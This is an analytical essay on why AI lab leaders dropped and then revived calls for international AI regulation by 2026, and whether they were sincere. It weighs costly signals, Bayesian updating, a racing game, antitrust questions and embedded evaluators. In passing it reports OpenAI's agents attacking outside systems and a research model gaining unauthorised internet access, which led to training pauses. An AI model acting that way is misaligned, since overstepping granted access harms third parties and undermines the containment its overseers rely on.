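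The timing is again a problem, because the first controls came seven months before OpenAI's proposal. They did not stop Altman from addressing a Beijing conference by video or China from signing the Bletchley declaration. Restricting a rival's technology also does not rule out agreements with it. The United States limited high-technology exports to the Soviet Union throughout the Cold War and still negotiated arms inspections. The controls explain the form of Altman's July 2024 proposal, which included a coalition of American allies and rules on AI exports, better than they explain why the calls faded.

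### American politics before the election

Politics had begun to shift before the 2024 election. In July, the Republican platform promised to repeal Biden's executive order on AI. *Vibe shifts*, a post on the AI investor's blog Air Street Press, argues that technology companies rushed to rebrand themselves as champions of American values as Trump's return became more likely. An article published that July about beating authoritarian rivals fits this description. OpenAI also wanted data centres and power plants, and would need the next administration's help to get them.

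But the blog post was written with hindsight, and some of its examples, such as OpenAI's partnership with the weapons maker Anduril, date from after the election. In July 2024 the election result was still uncertain and Biden's order was in force. Altman had reason to please both parties, and talk of American leadership appealed to both. Politics is a much better explanation for what came later, after Trump revoked the order and Altman told a friendly Senate committee that compulsory vetting would be disastrous.

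### How the leaders explained it

Amodei has given the most detailed explanation by a lab leader. In his June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he wrote that it had been hard to convince most policymakers of anything but a hands-off approach, so safety advocates, including Anthropic, had concentrated on modest measures such as transparency laws, chip controls and data on jobs. He wrote, "These are not enough, but they have felt like all that was possible." He added that even willing legislators would not have known what to require. He had learned from Anthropic's own safety policy that minor requirements could take up 95% of the compliance effort, while some of the biggest risks were left out.

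The second reason is more convincing, partly because it matches Anthropic's 2024 letter to California. The first fits badly with 2023, when Blumenthal and Hawley were ready to write licensing into law. Both are weak evidence, because Amodei was writing two or three years after the events, as the head of a company with a stake in the issue, in an essay that promoted its new legislative proposal. Both also make Anthropic's past caution look sensible. His January explanation blames other people's sensational language, although he had signed a statement that compared AI to nuclear war.

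OpenAI has said more about why it resumed its calls for an international institution than about why it stopped making them. Lehane pointed to the jump in AI capabilities to explain the renewed calls. Altman and Pachocki gave no reason for falling silent, since they claimed to have believed in an international organisation all along, but they did call the incentives of commercial and national competition "hard to escape".

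### What the return in 2026 suggests

By the summer of 2026 the leaders were making appeals again, even though most of the pressures that might explain their silence in 2024 had grown. If one of those pressures had silenced them, we would expect them to stay silent while it lasted.

| Proposed cause | Situation in 2026 | Effect on the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Danger seemed distant | Mythos alarmed security experts; OpenAI's agents attacked outside systems | Supports it |
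| Official bodies met the demand | The institutes remained, but Biden's order was gone | Weakens it slightly |
| Advocates inside OpenAI had left | Its new chief scientist and many lab employees called for tools to slow down | Supports it slightly |
| Investors campaigned against rules | AI donors gave more than $180 million before the midterms | Weakens it |
| Companies needed capital and faced rivals | OpenAI and Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public | Weakens it |
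| Rivalry with China | Chip controls remained, and Amodei wanted tighter ones | Weakens it, except as a reason for the US-led form |
| US politics turned | Trump rejected global regulation | Weakens it |

Later events weaken the commercial explanation most. Semafor reported in June 2026 that OpenAI had joined Anthropic "both in filing for an IPO and calling for a potential slowdown". A company preparing to go public has a strong commercial reason not to tell investors that its product may need to stop improving.

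Amodei's change of mind is the most informative case. In January 2026 he called the idea of stopping or substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable", but in September he wrote that companies must slow down. By then AI was speeding up its own development and OpenAI's agents had carried out their attack, while China was still a rival, the financial incentives remained and the same president was in office. Amodei had also written in January that much stronger action might become justified with "stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger". Because he stated this condition in advance, it is better evidence of why he changed his mind than an explanation made up afterwards, although he was the one who decided when it had been met.

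The leaders' appeals probably lost their audience when the danger stayed invisible, and money, rivalry and politics then made American leadership easier to talk about. But neither the timing nor the return can prove this. Altman probably decided what to write before 25 July, and he could have been anticipating the election result. Several slow pressures could also have combined without any one of them being tied to a particular date.

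The return of the calls in 2026 is ambiguous evidence about why they faded. Commercial pressure may have silenced the leaders in 2024 and still been present in 2026, but too weak to outweigh new reasons to speak. The politics had also changed somewhat. In June Amodei welcomed an executive order by Trump that slightly enlarged the government's role in AI, and by September both Bernie Sanders and Ted Cruz were taking the talk of extinction seriously, according to Fortune.

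Amba Kak, who helps run the AI Now Institute, explains the return differently. She thinks public fear had made it impossible for chief executives to oppose all regulation, so their next best move was to put themselves "in the driver's seat". Her explanation and the one based on visible danger predict almost the same dates, because the incidents that alarmed the leaders also alarmed the public.

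## Were the leaders sincere?

Asking whether the lab leaders were sincere means asking whether they believed in the danger, whether they wanted the institutions, and whether they would give up money or market share to get them. A chief executive can believe that AI might kill everyone and still not want inspectors in the company's data centres, or want the inspectors but refuse to give up anything for them. The evidence about the leaders' beliefs is much better than the evidence on the other two questions.

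### Four explanations

The leaders say they acted out of conviction. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that Anthropic had "tried to prioritize caution over speed and prudence over profit", even when this led people to accuse it of hype or regulatory capture. Some critics partly agree. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, thinks that Amodei believes what he says and that Altman and Musk don't, but adds that every proposal in Amodei's plan benefits Anthropic. If conviction explains the appeals, we would expect the leaders to have expressed the same fear before they had a product to protect, and in private as well as in public. We would also expect their appeals to become stronger as the danger grows, even when the timing is bad for business.

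In 2023, Andreessen and LeCun favored regulatory capture as an explanation for the calls, and David Sacks, a technology adviser to President Trump, revived it in 2026. Capture can work through fixed costs. If a yearly audit costs $5 million, a company with $10 billion in revenue spends 0.05% of its revenue on the audit, while a start-up with $10 million spends half of its revenue. The large company might welcome the rule because it burdens smaller rivals far more.

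Erick Erickson's Patriot Post column *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) makes this case at length. He cites the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines and in 40 years never approved a new major carrier. He also points out that Amodei asks for audits and transparency in his September essay but never mentions product liability, which would make Anthropic pay more the more harm its products did. This is his best point, because a company seeking protection would avoid liability, while a sincere one might accept it.

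The rest of the column is weaker. Erickson names Meta as the competitor most exposed to the rules, but he also reports that it made over $60 billion in profit last year, so it could easily afford audits. A ban on publishing model weights would hurt Meta, but not through fixed costs. He finds it suspicious that investors in Anthropic also fund campaigns to regulate AI, though people who were sincerely worried about AI might do both. He discloses at the end that Anthropic's model Claude wrote nearly all of the column, which is a reason to check its figures.

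OpenAI's opposition to SB 1047 is also hard to explain as regulatory capture. The California bill required yearly audits and applied only to very expensive models, so a company that wanted a barrier against rivals should have had some reason to support it. OpenAI may have been waiting for a federal rule it could shape more easily, but if the capture theory allows for that, it fits both support and opposition, and the company's position on the bill can't test it.

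According to the publicity theory, the leaders benefit from giving the warnings, because saying that a product might end the world suggests to investors that it is very powerful. Aronoff (2026), in *Sam Altman’s Personal Feelings About AI Are a Huge Distraction*, adds that talk about executives' opinions and moral character replaces talk about regulating their companies. If the theory is right, the warnings should be vague and cluster around product launches, share sales and scandals.

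The evidence of their sincerity is mixed. Fortune (2026) reported in June that both Altman and Amodei had withdrawn their earlier predictions of mass job losses as they prepared to sell shares, so they seem to adjust what they say to their audience. But that same summer they also talked more about slowing down, which was unlikely to appeal to new shareholders.

The last explanation is deferral, in which a company praises strict rules for the future to avoid modest ones now. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment made this kind of charge in April 2026, when he called an OpenAI paper of policy ideas, which ranged from public wealth funds to shorter working weeks, "comms work to provide cover for regulatory nihilism" (Goldman 2026, *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big*). If this explanation is right, a company will resist any rule that is close to taking effect, and the date for strict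 rules will keep moving back. This fits Altman's record from 2023 to 2025 well, but not OpenAI's request for binding rules in September 2026.

The four explanations don't exclude one another, since a leader can be convinced of the danger and also enjoy the publicity. Evidence helps only if it is much more likely under one explanation than under the others.

### Costly signals

A costly signal shows intent because someone without that intent would lose too much by sending it. *Decoding Intentions*, an October 2023 report by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner for the Georgetown University research centre CSET, applied the idea to AI. It defines costly signals as statements or actions for which the sender will suffer political, reputational or financial harm after backing down, and it distinguishes four types.

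- **Tying hands** means making a public commitment that would be embarrassing to break, such as a promise to test models before release.
- **Sunk costs** are costs that the sender pays at the start, for example by building testing facilities.
- **Installment costs** fall due over time. A company that agrees to continuing verification pays them for as long as the inspectors stay.
- **Reducible costs** also come at the start, but the sender can earn them back. Research that makes a model easier to interpret is expensive, and it may later improve the product.

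Toner sat on OpenAI's board when the report came out, and Altman reportedly tried to remove her over it. The report's third case study compares OpenAI, which had published a "system card" describing GPT-4's risks, with Anthropic, which had held back its chatbot Claude. The report treats Anthropic's delay as the more successful signal of commitment to safety. Anthropic did give up an early lead in what became an enormous market, but nobody knew in 2022 how large that market would be, so the delay probably looked like a smaller sacrifice then than it does now.

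Credible signals would also be useful to developers. Brundage, in *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*, argues that companies want the public to trust them and want to know that their competitors are taking precautions too. A sincere leader would therefore look for ways to prove that they are sincere.

Bayes' rule shows how much such a proof is worth. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that a leader is sincere, in the sense of being willing to accept a binding slowdown. The leader gives a speech asking for an international agency. If 90% of sincere leaders would give that speech, and 90% of insincere ones would too, the calculation is

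(0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 50%

and the observer has learned nothing. Now suppose the leader does something expensive that 50% of sincere leaders would do but only 10% of insincere ones. The act is five times likelier from the sincere, so

(0.5 × 0.5) ÷ (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 83%

If the leader had the same opportunity and didn't take it, the observer's belief should fall to about 36%. A missed opportunity is weaker evidence than one taken, because half of the sincere leaders would also have missed it.

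A second act of the same strength would raise the probability from 83% to 96%, but only if it were independent of the first. In 2026, several of the acts that required the most sacrifice from the companies followed the same security incident, which would have pushed both sincere and insincere leaders to act. Nobody has measured any of these probabilities, so the arithmetic is mainly useful for showing that the Senate testimony and the extinction statement, which required very little sacrifice, should not have changed anyone's estimate much in either direction.

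### Wanting a rule and racing without one

The most common accusation of hypocrisy is that the leaders asked governments to stop them from doing something they could have stopped doing themselves. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) lists this among the criticisms of *Pacing the Frontier*, the July 2026 employees' statement that Amodei signed. According to SmarterX, Altman said OpenAI had helped with the statement's wording. SmarterX's commentator summed up OpenAI's request as "You're asking the government to save you from yourself."

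A simple game shows why this isn't necessarily hypocrisy. Two companies, A and B, each decide whether to slow down or race. Each cell lists A's payoff first, then B's. The payoffs are invented, and higher is better.

| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B slows, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by slowing. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by slowing. So A races whatever B does, and B reasons the same way. Each ends up with 1, although both would prefer 3.

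Suppose a regulator fines each company 2 points for racing. If B slows down, A now gets 2 by racing and 3 by slowing down. If B races, A gets −1 by racing and 0 by slowing down. The same is true for B, so both companies slow down. Neither has changed its mind, and each had good reason to ask for the fine while it was still racing.

In an essay quoted by Lawfare, Anthropic's research institute wrote that it expected the company "would slow down or temporarily pause" if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same.

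But an insincere company could make the same argument. It depends heavily on A's payoff of 0 for slowing alone, which assumes that B quickly takes A's customers and that the danger arrives just as soon. This is plausible for a mid-ranked company but less so for a clear leader, whose restraint might delay all frontier AI development by months.

A sincere company should therefore behave differently from one making excuses. When legislators propose a specific rule that binds its rivals too, it should support the rule or propose amendments that would let it do so. It should state in advance what would make it slow down, so that outsiders can hold it to that. It should also help build ways to verify compliance before any rule exists, because companies' incentives can't change without them. By this test, OpenAI's letter on SB 1047 looks like an excuse because it proposed no amendment, while Anthropic's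 conduct over the same bill comes closer to passing.

Slowing down may also demand less of AI companies than it sounds. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Zvi quotes Daniel Eth, who writes about AI safety, comparing a pause to stepping on the brakes and pacing to not attaching a rocket engine to a car already going 65 miles an hour. Signing a statement that asks for tools to prevent that kind of acceleration requires fairly little of the signer.

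The leaders' refusal to sign the 2023 pause letter is also weak evidence that they were insincere. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* observes that people worried about extinction, including many with no company to protect, had long dismissed the idea of actively slowing AI.

### What they wrote before 2023

Altman wrote two blog posts about machine intelligence in February and March 2015, when he ran the start-up investor Y Combinator and before OpenAI existed. He called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In the second post, he wanted the US and all other governments to regulate its development, and he suggested safeguards such as keeping advanced projects on computers with no network connection. He thanked Amodei and others for reading the drafts.

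These posts count against the view that Altman invented the danger in 2023 to protect ChatGPT. They also contain an early version of what his critics complain about, because he thought ideal regulation would slow down bad developers and speed up good ones.

Musk's lawsuit made some of the private record public. On 25 May 2015 Altman emailed Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so someone other than Google should do it first. He proposed a project and promised that it would "aggressively support all regulation". This was much the same as what he was saying in public. But Musk was famously afraid of AI and Altman wanted his money, so the email is no better evidence of Altman's sincerity than a speech would be. *Empire of AI* (2025), Karen Hao's history of OpenAI, argues that Altman echoed Musk's language in public during this period to win him over.

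Two of Altman's colleagues also questioned his motives. In September 2017, during an argument with Musk over who should control OpenAI, Brockman and Sutskever wrote to Musk and Altman and asked Altman, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?" Both later wrote the IAEA proposal with him. Sutskever and Toner's testimony about Altman's honesty at the 2026 trial is not direct evidence of whether he feared AI, but it makes his statements less informative. If a person says whatever suits the listener, he is about equally likely to give a warning whether or not he believes it, so the warning leaves the observer's estimate at 50%.

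The 2018 charter is a better test, because keeping OpenAI's promise to stop competing with a safety-minded rival would require a large sacrifice. The charter's example of a typical trigger was a better-than-even chance that the rival would succeed within two years. The promise binds OpenAI only loosely, because OpenAI would decide whether the rival was safety-minded, whether it was close, and on what terms to help it. By September 2026, Karpf thought Anthropic was winning the race, and OpenAI was still competing with it. OpenAI could reply that the conditions had not been met, and no outsider could show otherwise.

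Altman also signed the Asilomar AI Principles of 2017, as StationLM's *The Last Invention* notes, and so did Hassabis. One of the principles is that developers should cooperate so that a race does not lead them to cut corners on safety.

The other two leaders have a different kind of early record. Amodei was a lead author of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), a research paper on how AI systems might cause accidents, while he worked at Google and had no company of his own. When Hassabis and his cofounders sold DeepMind to Google in 2014 for hundreds of millions of dollars, they reportedly required, as a condition of the sale, that the technology have no military use and that an ethics board oversee it. Google dropped the military promise in 2025, and Hassabis defended the decision.

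In April 2026 the *New Yorker* published an 18-month investigation that questioned Altman's trustworthiness, including on AI safety. Goldman, who describes the investigation, also reports accusations by Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI laws. Calvin alleges that OpenAI used intimidation to undermine SB 53, a California transparency bill, in 2025, and that it used its legal fight with Musk as a pretext for targeting critics, including Encode. If he is right, OpenAI was working against a much milder law than the one Altman had requested in 2023. Calvin is an interested party, but he also called OpenAI's April paper a real improvement on its earlier ones, which suggests that he doesn't criticize the company indiscriminately.

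### Sacks tells them to go ahead

After Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026, Sacks, a sceptic who had been the White House AI adviser until March, replied that Anthropic and OpenAI were the frontier and could set its pace themselves. If they did not want superintelligence, he wrote, they had only to agree not to build it (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). He told them to stop asking for a suspension of antitrust law "so you can form a cartel", and to stop demanding an approval process that would replace product liability.

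Sacks said in a Bloomberg interview that the companies seemed to be bargaining over something they were obliged to do anyway. 凤凰网's *白宫科技顾问抨击美AI巨头* (2026), a Chinese report of the interview, adds that he thought standards for transparency and audits were a good idea, provided the auditors were truly independent.

Sacks is an odd person to issue this challenge, because he would not have minded much if nobody slowed down. He told CBS News that the fear of AI was "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) reports that in May he and Zuckerberg helped persuade Trump not to sign an order creating a government testing regime. In August he mocked Amodei for wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the offices that issue American driving licences. Kahn replied in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s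 Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* (2026) that plenty of industries thrive under safety regulation.

His argument can still be right. In the game above, product liability works like the fine, because a company that expects to pay for the harm it causes has a reason to slow down regardless of what its rival does. But the catastrophes Amodei described might cost more than any company could pay.

Altman answered on 14 September that he welcomed a federal framework but that OpenAI did not need to wait for "an anti-trust exemption or legislation" before starting, according to Constantin's *Sam Altman* (2026). OpenAI now wrote a "safety case", an argument backed by evidence that a project is safe, before any training run it expected to increase capability significantly. Altman's answer largely concedes Sacks's point, because if the company could start without the government in September 2026,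 it could have started earlier.

The legal worry turned out to be real, though. Competitors who agree to limit output may break the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law. On 18 September, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI, alleging an illegal agreement to slow AI. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint relies on the companies' public statements, including Amodei's remark about needing a waiver and Altman's about not waiting for one. According to a summary by Vanderpool, the consumers argue that a slowdown would make their paid subscriptions less valuable.

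This lawsuit doesn't prove that a joint safety standard would be illegal, since anyone can sue. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption "a ruse". Antitrust law restricts only agreements between companies. It never stopped any of them from slowing down alone, so it can't excuse a company that did nothing.

### Pauses, evaluators and dismissals

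OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in the summer of 2026. Altman called it the first security incident he had felt in his gut, and he paused training, according to The AI Corner's *Sam Altman*. On 18 August OpenAI announced a two-week pause of some of its reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error. That November, OpenAI reported in "Managing frontier AI risk" that it had again paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models, from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet.

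Even a pause of eleven days sets a company back slightly. If a rival's training compute grows fivefold a year, it grows by about 5% in that time, and the company's idle chips still cost money. But both pauses followed containment failures. A company that cared only about lawsuits might also stop its machines after they had attacked somebody, so a sincere leader is less than five times as likely as an insincere one to have ordered these pauses. A pause before anything had gone wrong would have been much stronger evidence of sincerity.

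OpenAI's decision to delay its share sale is harder to dismiss as insincere. In June 2023 Altman said OpenAI would not go public because he might have to make "a very strange decision" that investors would dislike, according to Shin (2023), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI won’t go public now*. Three years later the company filed to go public. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI said it would hold off for the rest of the year while it continued its safety work. OpenAI thereby gave up, or at least delayed, raising a great deal of money. It may also have been a bad time to sell. ThePrint's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is slowing down* (2026) reports that Altman had just admitted to TIME that "we clearly had some missteps as a company". Anthropic carried on with its own share sale, which Karpf took as a sign that Amodei's concern came second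 to his commercial ambitions.

Anthropic's main act was to keep Amodei's September promise to give outside evaluators employee-like access. Altman had matched the promise the same day Amodei made it, according to Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*. In CSET's terms, such access is an installment cost, because the company incurs it each time the evaluators find something embarrassing.

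Karpf doubted that placing evaluators inside Anthropic would work. He argued that banks accept resident supervisors because the government can fine them, but Anthropic can send its evaluators home. He also asked who would pay the evaluators, and said that if they earn a fifth of what the engineers at the next desk earn, they will eventually apply for the engineers' jobs. He compared the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to expose fraud at the energy company Enron. Sacks likewise thought that METR, the nonprofit Amodei had named as a suitable evaluator, was too close to Anthropic's investors and staff.

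The first results are better than these critics expected. According to "An update on independent evaluators", Anthropic gave six METR staff access in October on terms that let them publish without its approval, though it could demand narrow redactions. On 5 November METR published its "Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026". METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as between March 2024 and October 2025, and criticised Anthropic's August risk report for understating the acceleration. A captured evaluator is unlikely to have published this while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster, and outsiders can't check whether that was the real reason.

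The estimate is also uncomfortable for Amodei, who had written in September that companies "must slow the pace". In October his own company was moving at double its earlier speed. He had not promised that Anthropic would slow down alone, and a month is very little time. However, having evaluators measure a company's speed does not slow it down.

OpenAI's record on outside scrutiny is more contested. On 9 October it dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". OpenAI said an investigation found they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He said talking to METR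 was his job. In a joint letter, the three said they feared that how OpenAI communicated about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. The Associated Press reported both accounts that month in "OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks".

Both accounts could be partly true. A company with dangerous models has good reason to restrict who discusses them and how, and three people can break those restrictions while trying to do something useful. But the dismissals came less than a month after Altman had promised evaluators the same access as employees, and evaluators depend on what employees feel free to tell them. OpenAI could have reduced the suspicion by publishing the investigation's findings, with secrets removed, or by letting METR describe the exchanges. In mid-November it appointed METR as one of four embedded assessors, which counts against it having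 wanted to keep METR out, though it kept the right to redact confidential information and to request delays in publication.

### Altman, Amodei and Hassabis

Altman probably believed in the danger. He wrote about it in public before OpenAI existed, and a wish to flatter Musk doesn't fully explain why he asked every government in the world to regulate a technology he hoped to build. Whether he wanted the agency is less clear. He often asked for it but never drafted a plan for it, and he found reasons to oppose most of the nearer rules, which fits the view that his proposal was a way to defer regulation. Until the summer of 2026 he had given up almost nothing for his position. The pauses and the postponed share sale have changed that somewhat, but both followed an embarrassing failure. In September he told Axios (*Sam Altman's sobering siren*, 2026) that progress on safety would set OpenAI's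 pace "from here on". That commitment is specific enough to check, though he could break it quietly.

The case that Amodei believed what he said is the strongest of the three, because he was doing technical work on AI accidents years before he had anything to gain from regulation. He has also sacrificed more. In 2025 he opposed the White House's attempt to stop states from regulating AI, and Anthropic reportedly refused some requests from federal law enforcement, while other technology leaders were courting the president, according to Quartz's *Tensions are brewing between Anthropic and the White House over AI regulation*. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release because of its hacking abilities and gave it only to selected partners, as *The Deferral Trap* recounts. That cost revenue, although calling a model "too dangerous to release" also advertises it.

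It is unclear whether Amodei would accept a loss that threatened Anthropic's position as a leading AI company. He believes that a careful company has to be among the leaders, because otherwise less careful companies or authoritarian governments will lead. He may be right. But if he believes this, then in his view whatever helps Anthropic win also makes the world safer, so most of his choices look the same whether he is guided by conviction or by ambition. Only a decision to let Anthropic fall behind would show the difference, and he has not yet made one.

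Hassabis is the hardest to judge, because he has asked for less and controls less. His demands when he sold DeepMind suggest that he took the danger seriously early on, and nothing in his record suggests that he stopped. His proposals became much more detailed in July 2026, when he suggested a regulator whose tests would bind Google's own models. He has said that he would support a pause if everyone else joined, which fits the payoff table exactly and requires nothing of him until they do. He also runs a division of a public company and can't commit Google to a large sacrifice by himself, so both his restraint and his promises are weak evidence of whether he is sincere.
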